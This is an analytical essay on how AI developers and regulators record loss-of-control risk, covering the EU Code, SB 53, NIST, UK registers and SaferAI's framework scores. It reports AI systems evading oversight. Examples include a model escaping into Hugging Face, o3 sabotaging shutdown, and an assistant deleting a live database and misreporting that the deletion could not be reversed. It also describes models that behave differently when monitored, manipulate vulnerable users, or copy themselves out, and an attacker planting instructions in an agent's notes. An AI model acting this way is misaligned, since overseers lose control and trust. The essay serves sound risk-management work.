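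The five categories may not last much longer. OpenAI announced a rewrite in August 2026 and plans to use it to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) notes that most of the current document dates from December 2023. It also reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said nobody was monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because the company had underestimated what the model could do, which is the kind of mistake a cautious interim assumption is meant to guard against.

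OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. OpenAI was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, describes safeguards for each stage, such as isolated environments during research and close monitoring during internal use. By early December, OpenAI appeared not to have published the new version of its Preparedness Framework, so the future of the Research Categories was unclear. In its separate governance framework for regulators, OpenAI says it will keep using and developing the Preparedness Framework alongside that document, which leaves the question open.

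Since August, OpenAI has required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as one called Sol. Under a rule like that, monitoring applies whether or not anyone has established that a model has long-range autonomy. OpenAI could then drop the category without leaving the next model less protected, but outsiders would lose a public list of the questions the company has promised to work on.

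## Requiring an entry by rule, whatever the evidence

OpenAI can keep, rewrite or drop its Research Categories because it wrote the policy that contains them. People who hold the fourth view would remove that choice for certain risks. A rule would name the risks, and every developer of a powerful enough model would have to assess them, even if the developer considers them unproven.

The main argument for such a rule is that a developer who wants evidence before opening an entry also decides how hard to look for it. If nobody has tested whether the coding agent can copy itself, the company can truthfully report that it has seen no sign of the problem. Requiring an entry means that somebody has to look. It also produces entries on the same risk from several companies, so a regulator can ask why one company rates the risk much lower than the others.

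### The European Union's four named risks

The EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are broadly large-scale harms that stem from those models' advanced capabilities. One way to meet that obligation is to follow the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission released in July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still satisfy the Act some other way. *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026), a newsletter report, reported 29 signatories in February 2026, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

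The Code's safety and security chapter opens with recitals, which are principles for interpreting its commitments. One recital applies the precautionary principle to risks for which the scientific data do "not yet permit a complete assessment". In practice, this means only that companies should extrapolate from current adoption rates and the direction of research when they identify risks. The safety team would have to consider what next year's coding agent might do with the same passwords, but it wouldn't have to treat the worst case as likely.

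A risk can enter the assessment by two routes. In the first, which is open-ended, the company lists possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, drawing on incidents, near misses and information from the authorities. It then decides which of them are systemic, based on considerations such as how quickly the harm could occur and how hard it would be to reverse. Unlike OpenAI's five criteria, these considerations don't include whether anyone can measure the risk.

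Under the second route, the company has no discretion. Four risks count as identified for every model the chapter covers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The European Commission defines loss of control as the inability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The loss doesn't have to be permanent, so the one-night escape would fit the definition, although it would be far too small to count as systemic. Misalignment appears only as one possible source of loss of control, so it would go in the "cause" cell of a hazard log.

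The list was partly a product of negotiation. Early drafts also included infringement of fundamental rights, according to Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm. That risk can now enter only by the first route, where a company can decide that it doesn't qualify.

### Scenarios, estimates and forecasts

For each identified risk, the company writes scenarios in which the harm happens, models the paths that lead to it, and estimates its probability and severity. In one scenario, the coding agent might use its passwords to switch off monitoring and then copy itself to outside servers. The safety team can't skip the exercise even if it finds this far-fetched. However, the number of scenarios and their level of detail need only be "appropriate", and another recital makes the degree of scrutiny proportionate to the risk. This requirement is circular when nobody knows how large the risk is. A company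 that first guesses that loss of control is a remote risk can justify writing a single short scenario, which is unlikely to change that guess.

The European Commission's text permits estimates in the form of scores, matrices, probability distributions and "other adequate formats", and one of its examples combines "probability: unlikely" with "impact: high". The safety team could therefore fill in its likelihood cell without a failure rate, but it couldn't leave the cell blank. A range of 0.01 to 10 per cent, with a note that the knowledge behind it is weak, would seem to be an adequate format too, so the team need not invent a rating.

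At the next step, the company has to define measurable tiers for each of the four named risks, based on the model's capabilities. At least one tier must be one that the model hasn't reached. For any other risk, the company can use different criteria if tiers don't suit that risk, but the Code offers no such alternative for the named four.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks a risk only if it is measurable, whereas the Code makes the company responsible for making the risk measurable. The Code's approach seems better, since a company that has to produce a measure has a reason to pay for the research. But the company may build its tiers from whatever it can already test, which for loss of control means abilities such as self-copying. Companies may add a model's propensities (its inclinations) to the definition of a tier, but they don't have to.

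The Code also requires the company to estimate, for each risk with tiers, when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. For example, if its most advanced model is at Tier 1 for loss of control, the company has to estimate when it will have one above Tier 1. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it has to explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

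A regulator could check some of these forecasts within months. Suppose a company forecasts, for each of three risks, a 10 per cent chance that its models will pass the current tier within six months, and they then pass all three. If the events were independent, the chance would be 0.1³, or one in a thousand. Capabilities tend to improve together, so the chance could be as high as 10 per cent, but the regulator would still have good reason to ask how the company makes its forecasts. A company with a good record would have shown that it can predict its models' capabilities, but it might still be bad at estimating harm.

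An entry that followed the Code would have most of what H73, the Nimrod's fire hazard, lacked. Senior managers would be responsible for the risk. The company would have to describe the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate its reasons for accepting the risk, and these could serve as triggers. For its most capable models, it would normally have to send an updated report every six months to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The company could go ahead with a model only after judging the risks acceptable with a safety margin for uncertainty.

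The Code doesn't require a hazard log, though. Companies must keep track of their key decisions, but they needn't keep this information in one place and can compile it when the AI Office asks. The reports have change logs, but each report usually covers one model, so anyone tracing the risk of loss of control across five models would have to piece the history together.

### California's narrower duty

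California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. Legislators passed it without waiting for proof, citing "concern" that advanced AI could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks, including loss of control.

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's archived copy of the law, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

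The statute therefore covers loss of control, but only narrowly. The one-night escape falls far short of the $1 billion threshold. Gradual loss of control doesn't qualify however many people it harms, because the harm doesn't come from a single incident. The words "foreseeable and material" also let a sceptical company argue that a risk it considers unproven isn't a catastrophic risk.

The main duty applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must write, follow and publish a framework that covers ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards and the risks of using models internally. The passage on internal use specifically covers models that circumvent oversight, so it closely fits the coding agent. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they have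 made of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

*What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, an online commentary, puts the law's verb "approaches" in quotation marks. The verb matters because a company has to describe how it approaches assessing catastrophic risk, but the law doesn't require scenarios, a probability or a forecast. It is unclear how much work a company has to do on a risk it considers remote.

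### NIST's advice on what nobody can measure

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary, but two of its provisions deal directly with incomplete hazard-log entries. Under MEASURE 1.1, an organisation chooses ways to measure its AI risks, starting with the most significant, and documents the risks it "will not – or cannot" measure. NIST's *Measure*, part of a playbook that accompanies the framework, suggests adding a justification. Under MEASURE 3.2, organisations consider how to track risks that current techniques can't easily assess. The playbook's suggestions include making particular people responsible for the tracking, paying outsiders to report flaws, and consulting people the system might affect.

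Following this advice, the safety team would write "not measured" in its likelihood cell, explain why, and name someone to monitor the risk. This comes closer to recording the state of knowledge than the EU's compulsory estimate does. However, the playbook also suggests that organisations determine the "rate of occurrence" of difficult-to-measure risks when they decide whether to go ahead with a new version. That weakens the advice, because a team that could determine this rate would have little need of MEASURE 3.2.

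NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page describes the 2023 version as "being revised", and the agency plans to update the playbook afterwards. According to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the White House told the agency in a July 2025 plan to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. None of these topics appears in MEASURE 1.1 or MEASURE 3.2, so the plan itself gives no reason to expect changes to either measure, although a general revision could still affect them.

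NIST's framework also has some indirect influence in California, because SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national standards. OpenAI names the framework among the standards that inform its approach.

| | EU Code | SB 53 | NIST's two provisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Voluntary way to meet a binding law | Binding on large developers | Voluntary |
| Loss of control | Always assessed | Covered if "foreseeable and material" and large enough | Not named |
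| Likelihood | Compulsory estimate, in words or numbers | No estimate required | A documented gap, with the reason |
| Who receives the result | The AI Office, plus a public summary where necessary | The public, plus the Office of Emergency Services for internal use | Nobody outside the organisation |

### OpenAI's loss-of-control entry

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, from May 2026, gives an idea of what these rules produce. Its entry for loss of control has three tiers.

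| Tier | Ability to do work | Ability to avoid oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliably completes complex tasks with many steps, but falls short of experts | Deceives only in narrow tests that strongly prompt it to |
| 2 | Roughly matches an expert on complex, sustained tasks | Reliably evades detection in a variety of tests, including monitoring of its chain of thought |
| 3 | Outdoes the best experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods | Monitoring cannot reliably detect, or rule out, that it is evading human control |

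This table sets rough levels for much the same abilities that OpenAI had left without thresholds in its Research Categories. The rules therefore led OpenAI to write down something it had not published voluntarily, which is the best evidence for the rules.

OpenAI calls the tiers "exploratory", except where they concern AI self-improvement, and warns that they may change substantially. The tiers also rely on skill at work and skill at avoiding oversight rising together. A model that could evade every monitor but wrote mediocre software would match Tier 2 or 3 for avoiding oversight and Tier 1 for work, and OpenAI doesn't explain where it would put such a model.

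OpenAI says it estimates the probability and severity of harm from loss of control, but the document contains neither estimate. It also doesn't forecast when a model will reach the next tier or list the safeguards that each tier would require, although the Code calls for both in a company's full framework. The document is a public summary, and the Code lets companies remove sensitive material from such summaries, so these gaps don't show that OpenAI has failed to do the work, and the AI Office may have seen more.

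The entry on harmful manipulation is weaker. It has no tiers, and OpenAI says it is in the early stages of working out how to assess the risk. OpenAI does not include manipulation in its list of risks whose probability and severity it currently estimates. On its face, this falls short of the Code, which requires an estimate and measurable tiers for all four named risks. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release deals with manipulation better than testing beforehand. That may well be true, and would be a reason to prefer monitoring, but OpenAI could still estimate the risk that remains.

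### An empty form or something to question

Critics object that a company can satisfy a rule like this by just filling in a form, and OpenAI's document gives them some support. Its definition of loss of control combines a phrase from the EU Code with California's list of crimes. Its four categories are the Code's four named risks, so the open-ended route added nothing to the published list. OpenAI may have searched and found no fifth risk, but a company that only copied the required headings would have ended up with the same four. A fixed list may also draw attention away from risks that aren't on it, such as those that arise between AI agents.

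The objection is strongest in California. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the American advocacy group ARI, points out that the law has no systematic way to verify that companies keep their published commitments. Enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblower tips and the state attorney general's suspicions, so an empty entry could go unnoticed for years.

Supporters reply that even an entry with little detail gives a regulator somewhere to start. OpenAI says it estimates the probability of harm from loss of control, so the AI Office can ask for the figure, the scenario behind it and the tests that support it. If OpenAI had written nothing, officials would first have to argue that the company should have considered the risk.

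Under the European Commission's Code, the AI Office also receives the results of each relevant evaluation, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each, and it can ask for more. An official who read the samples might notice, for example, that a test of whether a model evades monitoring never gave the model a reason to hide anything.

The Code excuses a company from a six-monthly update if nothing has changed, including the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances (what its tools and permissions allow it to do). OpenAI's version mentions only material changes in capabilities. The coding agent could become more dangerous without any new capability if staff gave it more passwords or if further training made it more inclined to misuse them. OpenAI separately promises an update when a model's use or its integration into the company's systems materially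 increases the risk, which should cover the passwords, but it gives no example that covers a change in the model's inclinations.

The supporters' reply works only if officials ask such questions. H73 had an entry and an independent adviser, but the adviser signed off the work without reading the reports. It is too early to know whether the AI Office will do better. Hill's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the Office could enforce the rules for new models only from August 2026, and has to wait another year for existing ones. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that in July the Office discussed with signatories how information about models' behaviour in real use could support risk assessments, which is encouraging but falls short of an inspection.

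Officials will probably learn least from the likelihood cell, the part of the entry that looks most like a conventional hazard log. If the safety team writes "unlikely" there, an official has no independent figure to compare it with. For a risk that nobody can quantify, the Code's requirement to describe when the company's reasoning would stop holding is more useful. Suppose the team accepts the risk from its coding agent because the agent can't reach outside servers, and writes that this reasoning would fail if anyone connected the agent to the internet. An official can then check the network settings to see whether that has happened.

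## Scanning for new risks outside the log

An official can check the coding agent's network settings only because somebody wrote down why they matter. A risk that nobody has thought of has no row in the log, so there is nothing to check. People who hold the fifth view would keep the log for known hazards, which a team can assign, control and eventually close. They would look for new risks through a separate process and add the ones that need an entry to the log.

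It makes sense to keep scanning separate from the log partly because false alarms do more harm in a log than in a scan. If ninety of a log's hundred rows were false alarms, people would stop reading it. A scan with the same record could still be well worth the money if the other ten were serious risks that everyone had missed.

### How a scan works

Horizon scanning begins with weak signals, early, ambiguous signs that something may be changing. A company that runs coding agents might collect odd log files, customer complaints, research papers and reports of accidents elsewhere. For example, an engineer might mention that an agent has been saving notes in a shared folder and reading them at the start of later tasks, although nobody designed it to have a memory.

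Next, the scanners quickly filter the signals by merging duplicates, removing anything already in the log, and asking whether each remaining signal could plausibly lead to serious harm. The notes pass this filter because staff have been assuming that restarting the agent gives them a clean copy.

Experts then score the remaining risks. In the Delphi method, each expert answers alone, sees a summary of the other answers and may then revise. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study of 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of them, the experts estimated at least a 10 per cent probability of catastrophic harm within five years if current trends continued. Such harm included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

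Scores like these don't filter much out, since a 10 per cent cut-off would let through three-quarters of the list. They also imply that, on average, at least 18 × 0.1 = 1.8 of the areas will produce a catastrophe within five years. That may be right, particularly as a very expensive cyberattack could qualify without killing anyone, but a scanning team would still need another way to decide where to start.

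The scanners write scenarios for the signals that remain. In one, an attacker hides an instruction in the agent's notes. Staff notice strange behaviour and restart the agent, which reads the notes and resumes the behaviour. Writing this down turns a curiosity into a hazard that an engineer can log: the agent can write to storage that persists after a restart.

The last step is to add the risk to the log, watch it or drop it. A decision to watch should specify the event that would reopen the question, and a decision to drop should include a reason so that the next scan doesn't repeat the work.

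### Britain's two lists

The UK government runs a process like this for national emergencies. Its *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of an internal list, the National Security Risk Assessment. According to its *Risk assessment methodology* (2023), officials found risks for an earlier edition by consulting government departments, scientists, universities and industry.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published an undated Cabinet Office document that explains how a new risk joins the internal list. A department proposes it, with reasons and original sources, and a steering group from across government discusses it. The risk must amount to a civil emergency or a serious threat to national security. In general, there must also be evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance that it will happen in the next year. For attacks, the department can instead offer credible evidence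 that somebody has the intent and the capability, and that the country is vulnerable. (In one place the document converts 1 in 100,000 to 0.00001 per cent, which is a hundred times too small.)

Loss of control fits these rules badly. There are no accident records that could show a 1 in 100,000 chance, and the other route requires an attacker. A department could try arguing that a misaligned model counts as an attacker, but it would then need credible evidence of the model's intent.

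The steering group also considers whether a scenario has consequences that other entries don't cover. It could reasonably leave out an AI agent shutting down the electricity grid, because the register already includes a national power outage and emergency planners need the same generators whatever the cause. A safety team shouldn't apply this rule to a hazard log, because preventing a blackout caused by an agent requires different controls from preventing one caused by a storm.

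The government puts risks that fall short "under review" for later consideration. One accepted reason is that there is too little evidence to assess them, so risks the government can't yet score have a formal place.

The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) counts 95 risks in the register, all of them acute, meaning sudden events that need an emergency response. It treats AI as a chronic risk, which causes harm gradually over years. The government's separate *Chronic Risks Analysis* lists "impacts from use and capability of artificial intelligence" as one of 26 chronic risks. Officials thought conventional probability-based assessment worked less well for such persistent, interconnected risks, so they reviewed the literature, held workshops about possible futures, and mapped which chronic and acute risks were most likely to affect one another.

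The document also describes a similar exercise for organisations. A group picks several chronic risks, perhaps at random so that members rely less on their preconceptions, and writes short scenarios in which the risks combine. In the document's example, AI-designed ransomware makes cyberattacks worse just as firms fail to find enough security staff. The group keeps the most challenging scenario, traces its consequences up to twenty years ahead and chooses three measures to prioritise. This produces plans without estimating any probabilities, but the process is slow. The government describes its own analysis as a snapshot and promises a new one before the end of the current Parliament, which could last until 2029.

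The chronic label suits gradual loss of control much better than the one-night escape. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, criticised the 2023 register for leaving AI out of its acute risks, and pointed out that AI could worsen accidents and cyberattacks. By 2026, the people responsible for each acute risk had to show how chronic risks such as AI contribute to it. This requirement covers AI-assisted cyberattacks, which fit under the existing entry for cyberattacks. It helps less with a sudden loss of control that resembles none of the existing entries.

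### Pairing stories with estimates

Most methods proposed for AI focus on one part of a scan. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) focus on writing and scoring scenarios. They worry that analysts treat the worst disaster on record as the worst possible, and so never assign a probability to anything nobody has imagined.

Their model is an American terrorism insurance programme that sends insurers a description of a fictional attack and has them estimate their losses. In one exercise, a car bomb containing radioactive caesium explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. The description includes the amount of explosive, the wind direction and the neighbourhoods downwind, so an insurer can look up which insured buildings and workers are in the affected area.

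For AI, an agency would write a similarly detailed story about a catastrophe and send it to a separate group of underwriters, the people who price risks for insurers. The underwriters would estimate how likely the event is over a given period and how much it would cost. Meanwhile, they would update their estimates for accidents that had really happened. The agency would combine the two sets of figures into a new estimate of total risk, publish it with the story, and start on another. It would stop when the next story no longer seemed worth the cost of writing and pricing.

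Carpenter and colleagues sketch one such story, in which a terrorist uses a model to design a nerve agent and spreads it on the New York subway, where 5,000 people ride in the contaminated carriages. They don't estimate its probability or cost. Their results are mathematical, and they report no trial of the procedure. For each imagined risk, let λ be the expected number of events a year, ξ the average loss from each, and π the share of the risk that an analyst would notice without organised speculation. The analyst then underestimates the expected annual loss by (1 − π)λξ. If underwriters expect a $10 billion disaster once a century, the expected loss is $100 million a year, and an analyst with π = 0.3 misses $70 million of it.

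However, the formula measures the shortfall against the underwriters' estimate, which may itself be wrong. If the disaster would really happen once in a thousand years, the true expected loss is $10 million a year. An analyst who ignored the risk would be wrong by $10 million, and the underwriters would be wrong by $90 million. Because frightening stories can inflate estimates, Carpenter and colleagues keep the writers and the underwriters apart, so that the underwriters feel free to call a vivid story very unlikely.

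The terrorism exercise is also a limited precedent, because insurers mainly have to estimate losses, and they have long experience of what damaged buildings and injured workers cost. The exercise doesn't show that they can estimate how often something unprecedented will happen, which is harder.

The stories could be useful even if the probabilities are poor. Carpenter and colleagues want each story to include a point at which somebody could have changed the outcome. In the subway story, a monitoring system could flag the terrorist's request to the model, and security agencies could then check laboratories for the necessary materials. A safety team could put both measures in the controls column of a log without knowing λ.

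If every story were published, though, terrorists could learn from them, and a misaligned model that had read them might choose a course of action nobody had written about. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some stories private, which would leave fewer outsiders able to correct them.

### Signs of loss of control

Intelligence analysts have another way of watching for events without precedent. During the Cold War, they listed the troop movements and other preparations they would expect to see before an attack, then looked for them. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report from the American think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, applies this method to AI. It calls a behaviour to watch for an "indicator" and documented evidence of that behaviour an "indication".

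The seven proposed indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised resource acquisition, goal misgeneralisation (competently pursuing the wrong goal in a new situation) and drift away from aligned behaviour. Several come with signs that a company could monitor. For example, unusual permission requests or unexpected network connections may mean that an agent is acquiring resources, and unlogged changes to a model may indicate drift.

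The report also describes experiments in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs, although clearer instructions reduced such behaviour in later tests. In a real incident in 2025, a coding assistant deleted a company's live database during a freeze on changes. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and wrongly told its user that the deletion could not be reversed.

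A set of warning levels turns these observations into an overall judgement. The table shortens their descriptions.

| Level | What observers would see |
|---|---|
| 0, Baseline | No signs in research, testing or real use |
| 1, Low | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, Medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings about the same indicator |
| 3, High | Consistent incidents across different uses, or two or more indicators together |
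| 4, Severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5, Emergency | Controls fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective, harm on a large scale |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues don't say which level the world is at now, and their definitions make it hard to work out. They see three indicators (deception, self-preservation and scheming) in behaviour like the database assistant's, and the deletion did measurable harm. If a case like that is enough for Level 4, the world reached Level 4 in 2025. If Level 4 also requires widespread incidents, the same case supports only Level 3, which needs just two indicators together. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face raises a similar problem, because it began in an evaluation but reached another company's live systems.

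Some signs are also weaker evidence than others. One of the report's examples of goal misgeneralisation is that about 12 per cent of a large sample of AI-generated code files had security flaws. Human programmers write insecure code too, so such flaws are weak evidence of a coming loss of control. Suppose 1 per cent of systems are heading for a loss of control, and a certain sign appears in 90 per cent of those and 30 per cent of the rest. The probability that a system with the sign is one of the 1 per cent is 0.009 ÷ (0.009 + 0.297), or about 3 per cent. That is triple the original probability and a good reason to look more closely, but most systems with the sign are still fine.

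The levels would be more useful if each came with an action, as a trigger in a hazard log does. The institute plans to publish mitigation strategies separately, but a company could choose its own actions sooner. For example, it could decide in advance to move an agent to isolated servers after an unexplained network connection, and keep it there until somebody has explained the connection.

### Testing without a list of harms

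A red team is a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses. Usually it has a specific goal, such as getting a model to help with a pathogen. In open-ended red teaming, testers get the system, realistic tools and plenty of time, and they report anything that worries them. A second tester tries to reproduce each finding, and someone then decides whether it is a known hazard, a new one or a harmless oddity. An open-ended search might well have found the agent's notes, which were in a folder that a tester checking for forbidden outputs would have had no reason to open.

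Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI agents, crowdsourced examples of agents misbehaving. According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, some models complied while a test was plainly under way and changed strategy when monitoring seemed to relax. The search was only partly open-ended, because Palisade had asked specifically for misalignment.

Testers are limited by what they think of trying. Carpenter and colleagues add that even open-ended testing can't fully reveal the risks of a model that hides its abilities. Testers can also miss a risk by chance. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite research in which models learned to manipulate vulnerable users while behaving properly with everyone else, even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable. If fifty testers resemble a random sample of all users in that case, the chance that none of them is vulnerable is 0.98⁵⁰, or about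 36 per cent.

A company can roughly estimate how many problems its testers have missed by using two teams that don't talk to each other. Suppose the first team finds 12 problems, the second finds 10, and 6 are the same. The second team found half of the first team's problems, so its 10 may be about half of all the problems, which suggests a total of about 20. Together the teams found 16, so perhaps four remain. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way. The estimate is usually too low when some problems are much easier to find than others, and it leaves out problems that neither team is able to find.

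### How well scanning has done

Covid-19 was the best-known test of Britain's risk register, and the result was mixed. The UK government had long listed a pandemic among the most serious risks facing the country, but it based its planning scenario on an illness like influenza.

In the 2026 register, officials instead plan for "disease X", a pathogen that nobody has yet identified. They give such a pandemic a 5 to 25 per cent chance over five years and assume that up to half the population could develop symptoms. This is a useful precedent for a broad loss-of-control entry because it shows that a team can plan for a consequence without specifying its cause. Such planning is easier for pandemics because hospital staff already know roughly what effects to expect.

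Some recent additions to the register followed related events. The UK government added "digital resilience failure" after the global IT outage of July 2024, and a cyberattack on water infrastructure after reports of attacks on the water sector. These additions are not evidence that the scan identifies risks early, although learning from accidents is sensible and officials may already have had either risk under review.

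Scans are hard to score properly. A long enough list will include almost any disaster under some heading, and a warning that leads people to prevent a disaster can look like a false alarm. As with other forecasts of rare events, a few years without a disaster would be weak evidence that the published probabilities were too high, and wouldn't show whether the list had missed a risk.

The low cost of scanning is therefore a stronger reason to do it than its record of successful predictions. Paying a few people to read incident reports costs a company very little compared with one serious accident, so a scan could be worthwhile even if it rarely found anything, provided somebody acts on what it does find.

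### When no log takes up the finding

In February 2026 the Cabinet Office answered a parliamentary question about whether the next National Risk Register would include loss-of-control scenarios. In the written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, the responsible minister neither promised to include them nor ruled it out (Jarvis, 2026). He noted that AI is classed as a chronic risk and that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology keeps a separate AI risk register, which does include loss of control. The National Risk Register's next edition followed in July, and its guide describes several new entries, none of them about loss of control.

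So somebody in government had identified and recorded the risk, and a specialist department may well be the best place for it. But hospitals, councils and businesses use the national register to plan for emergencies, and an entry in a department's own register doesn't give them a scenario to prepare for.

The same thing can happen inside a company without anyone behaving badly. The scanning team sends a memo about the agent's notes and considers its work done. The log's administrator finds the memo too vague to enter and waits for more detail. The agent's project team never sees the memo, or sees it but does not want to take on a new hazard just before a release. If findings have to pass through four people and each person loses one in five, only 41 per cent (0.8⁴) reach the log.

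A company can reduce these losses by addressing each finding to a named person, who must accept or reject it in writing by a set date. Rejected findings would go back to the scanners with a reason, and a senior manager would settle any disputes. Having the log's administrator attend the scanning meetings would also help, since a vague finding is easier to clarify in conversation than by memo.

The log must also have room for what the scan finds. New findings rarely come with a likelihood or a reliable test. If the log includes only measurable risks, many of the discoveries that the company set up the scan to make will stay in the scanners' files. A company that wants a separate scan therefore needs something like a placeholder entry, with an owner and an expiry date, for findings that nobody can measure yet.

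## Do registers leave out what cannot be quantified?

AI developers don't publish their internal risk registers, so outsiders can't check directly whether those registers include only measurable risks. The closest public evidence is the developers' frontier safety frameworks, which SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, has scored in unusual detail.

### Twelve frameworks and 780 scores

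*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. Within each area, the criteria the researchers think more important carry more weight. Each company received one of seven possible scores on each criterion, from 0 per cent for no mention to 100 per cent for an exemplary commitment. The researchers published their reasoning for all 780 scores.

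The median overall score was 18 per cent. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, just ahead of OpenAI with 33, and Cohere scored lowest with 8. A company that copied the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median, so most companies could promise a good deal more by adopting commitments that others have already made.

However, a company that copied the best commitments would score only 39 per cent on risk analysis, compared with 75 per cent on governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from banks and nuclear plants, but that good methods for analysing the risks of advanced AI may not exist yet. If so, some of the gaps in analysis exist because the risks are hard to measure.

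### What the frameworks leave out

Nine of the twelve companies scored 0 on commitments to look for risks that nobody has identified yet, for example through open-ended red teaming. The other three scored at most 10 per cent. Amazon and G42, an Emirati technology company, hinted that red teaming might find new risks, and the chipmaker NVIDIA wrote that it might test for "emerging risks".

The zeros make the problem look slightly worse than it is. Under a separate heading for monitoring after release, Meta and Cohere each got 50 per cent for having some process that could find new kinds of risk. Meta's process consists of workshops and exercises in which experts think up threats, although the company doesn't say how often it will hold them. Cohere's is mostly about security flaws. Meta also got 75 per cent for a commitment to feed new risks back into its assessments. So a few companies promise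 to look for new risks after release, but hardly any promise to look beforehand.

Companies also rarely explain why they left a risk out. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10 per cent for giving reasons. OpenAI and Meta publish criteria for including a risk, but Stelling and colleagues found that neither explains why the excluded risks don't meet them. That seems slightly unfair to OpenAI, which gave reasons for moving nuclear capabilities and long-range autonomy to its lower tier.

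Loss of control is different because several companies include it but say little about what they would do. The median score for measures against it was 6 per cent and the best, OpenAI's, was 30 per cent, whereas the best score for protecting a model from theft was 74 per cent. Google wrote that it was "actively researching approaches" to the most worrying models. Anthropic promised to develop an argument that such models were safe, but gave no plan for doing so. OpenAI listed properties that a safe model might have, such as being unable to carry out tasks on its own, but set no measurable threshold for them. The equivalent in a hazard log would be an entry for loss of control with "research" listed as the control.

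### Few numbers even for the risks that get in

Most of the risks that companies include have no numbers attached, which suggests that companies don't leave risks out because they can't quantify them. None of the twelve companies published probability or severity scores for its risk models or stated how much risk it would accept as a combination of severity and probability. OpenAI gives figures for how bad a severe harm would be, but doesn't say what probability of one it would accept.

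Numbers are almost as rare for safeguards. A company could promise, for example, that fewer than 1 per cent of attempts to trick a model into ignoring its restrictions will succeed, but no company scored above 10 per cent for a commitment of that kind.

These documents therefore consistently include biological weapons and cyberattacks without giving a likelihood for either, but companies can test their models for these risks. The claim that registers leave out what nobody can quantify is false if "quantify" means "give a probability". The evidence is still consistent with a narrower claim, that companies prefer risks for which they can test a model's abilities.

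xAI's framework has both kinds of entry. For misuse, the company set a threshold of more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or attacks on critical infrastructure. It also discusses loss of control, but it set no threshold for that. The missing number didn't keep the risk out of the framework, but it did leave a reader with no idea how much of the risk xAI would accept.

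Cohere comes closest to a conventional register, since it rates the likelihood and severity of individual harms from low to very high. It also got the highest score of the twelve, 75 per cent, for putting the most severe and probable risks first. Yet it leaves out risks from autonomous models because it considers the methods for assessing them immature. One company can't establish a pattern, but a sceptic would expect a likelihood column to lead to this kind of omission.

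### How far to trust the scores

Stelling and colleagues scored only what companies had published in their frameworks. A company with a vague framework would score badly even if its internal register were thorough, and breaking good promises would not lower a company's score. xAI, for instance, promised to share its evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card. The scores also reflect whether a commitment exists and not its quality, so a company could score well for a capability threshold that is far too high.

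Scoring also involves judgement. A commitment that a company "partially" addresses gets 25 per cent and one it "moderately" addresses gets 50, and reasonable people could disagree about which word fits. The researchers gave lower scores for phrases like "we may consider", which is partly why Meta (21 per cent) finished just ahead of Google (20 per cent). Another rating project, AI Lab Watch, looked at a broader range of evidence and gave Google 20 per cent and Meta 5, so the order of the companies is not very reliable. The zeros are more reliable, because it is easier to agree that a document never mentions something than on how well it addresses it.

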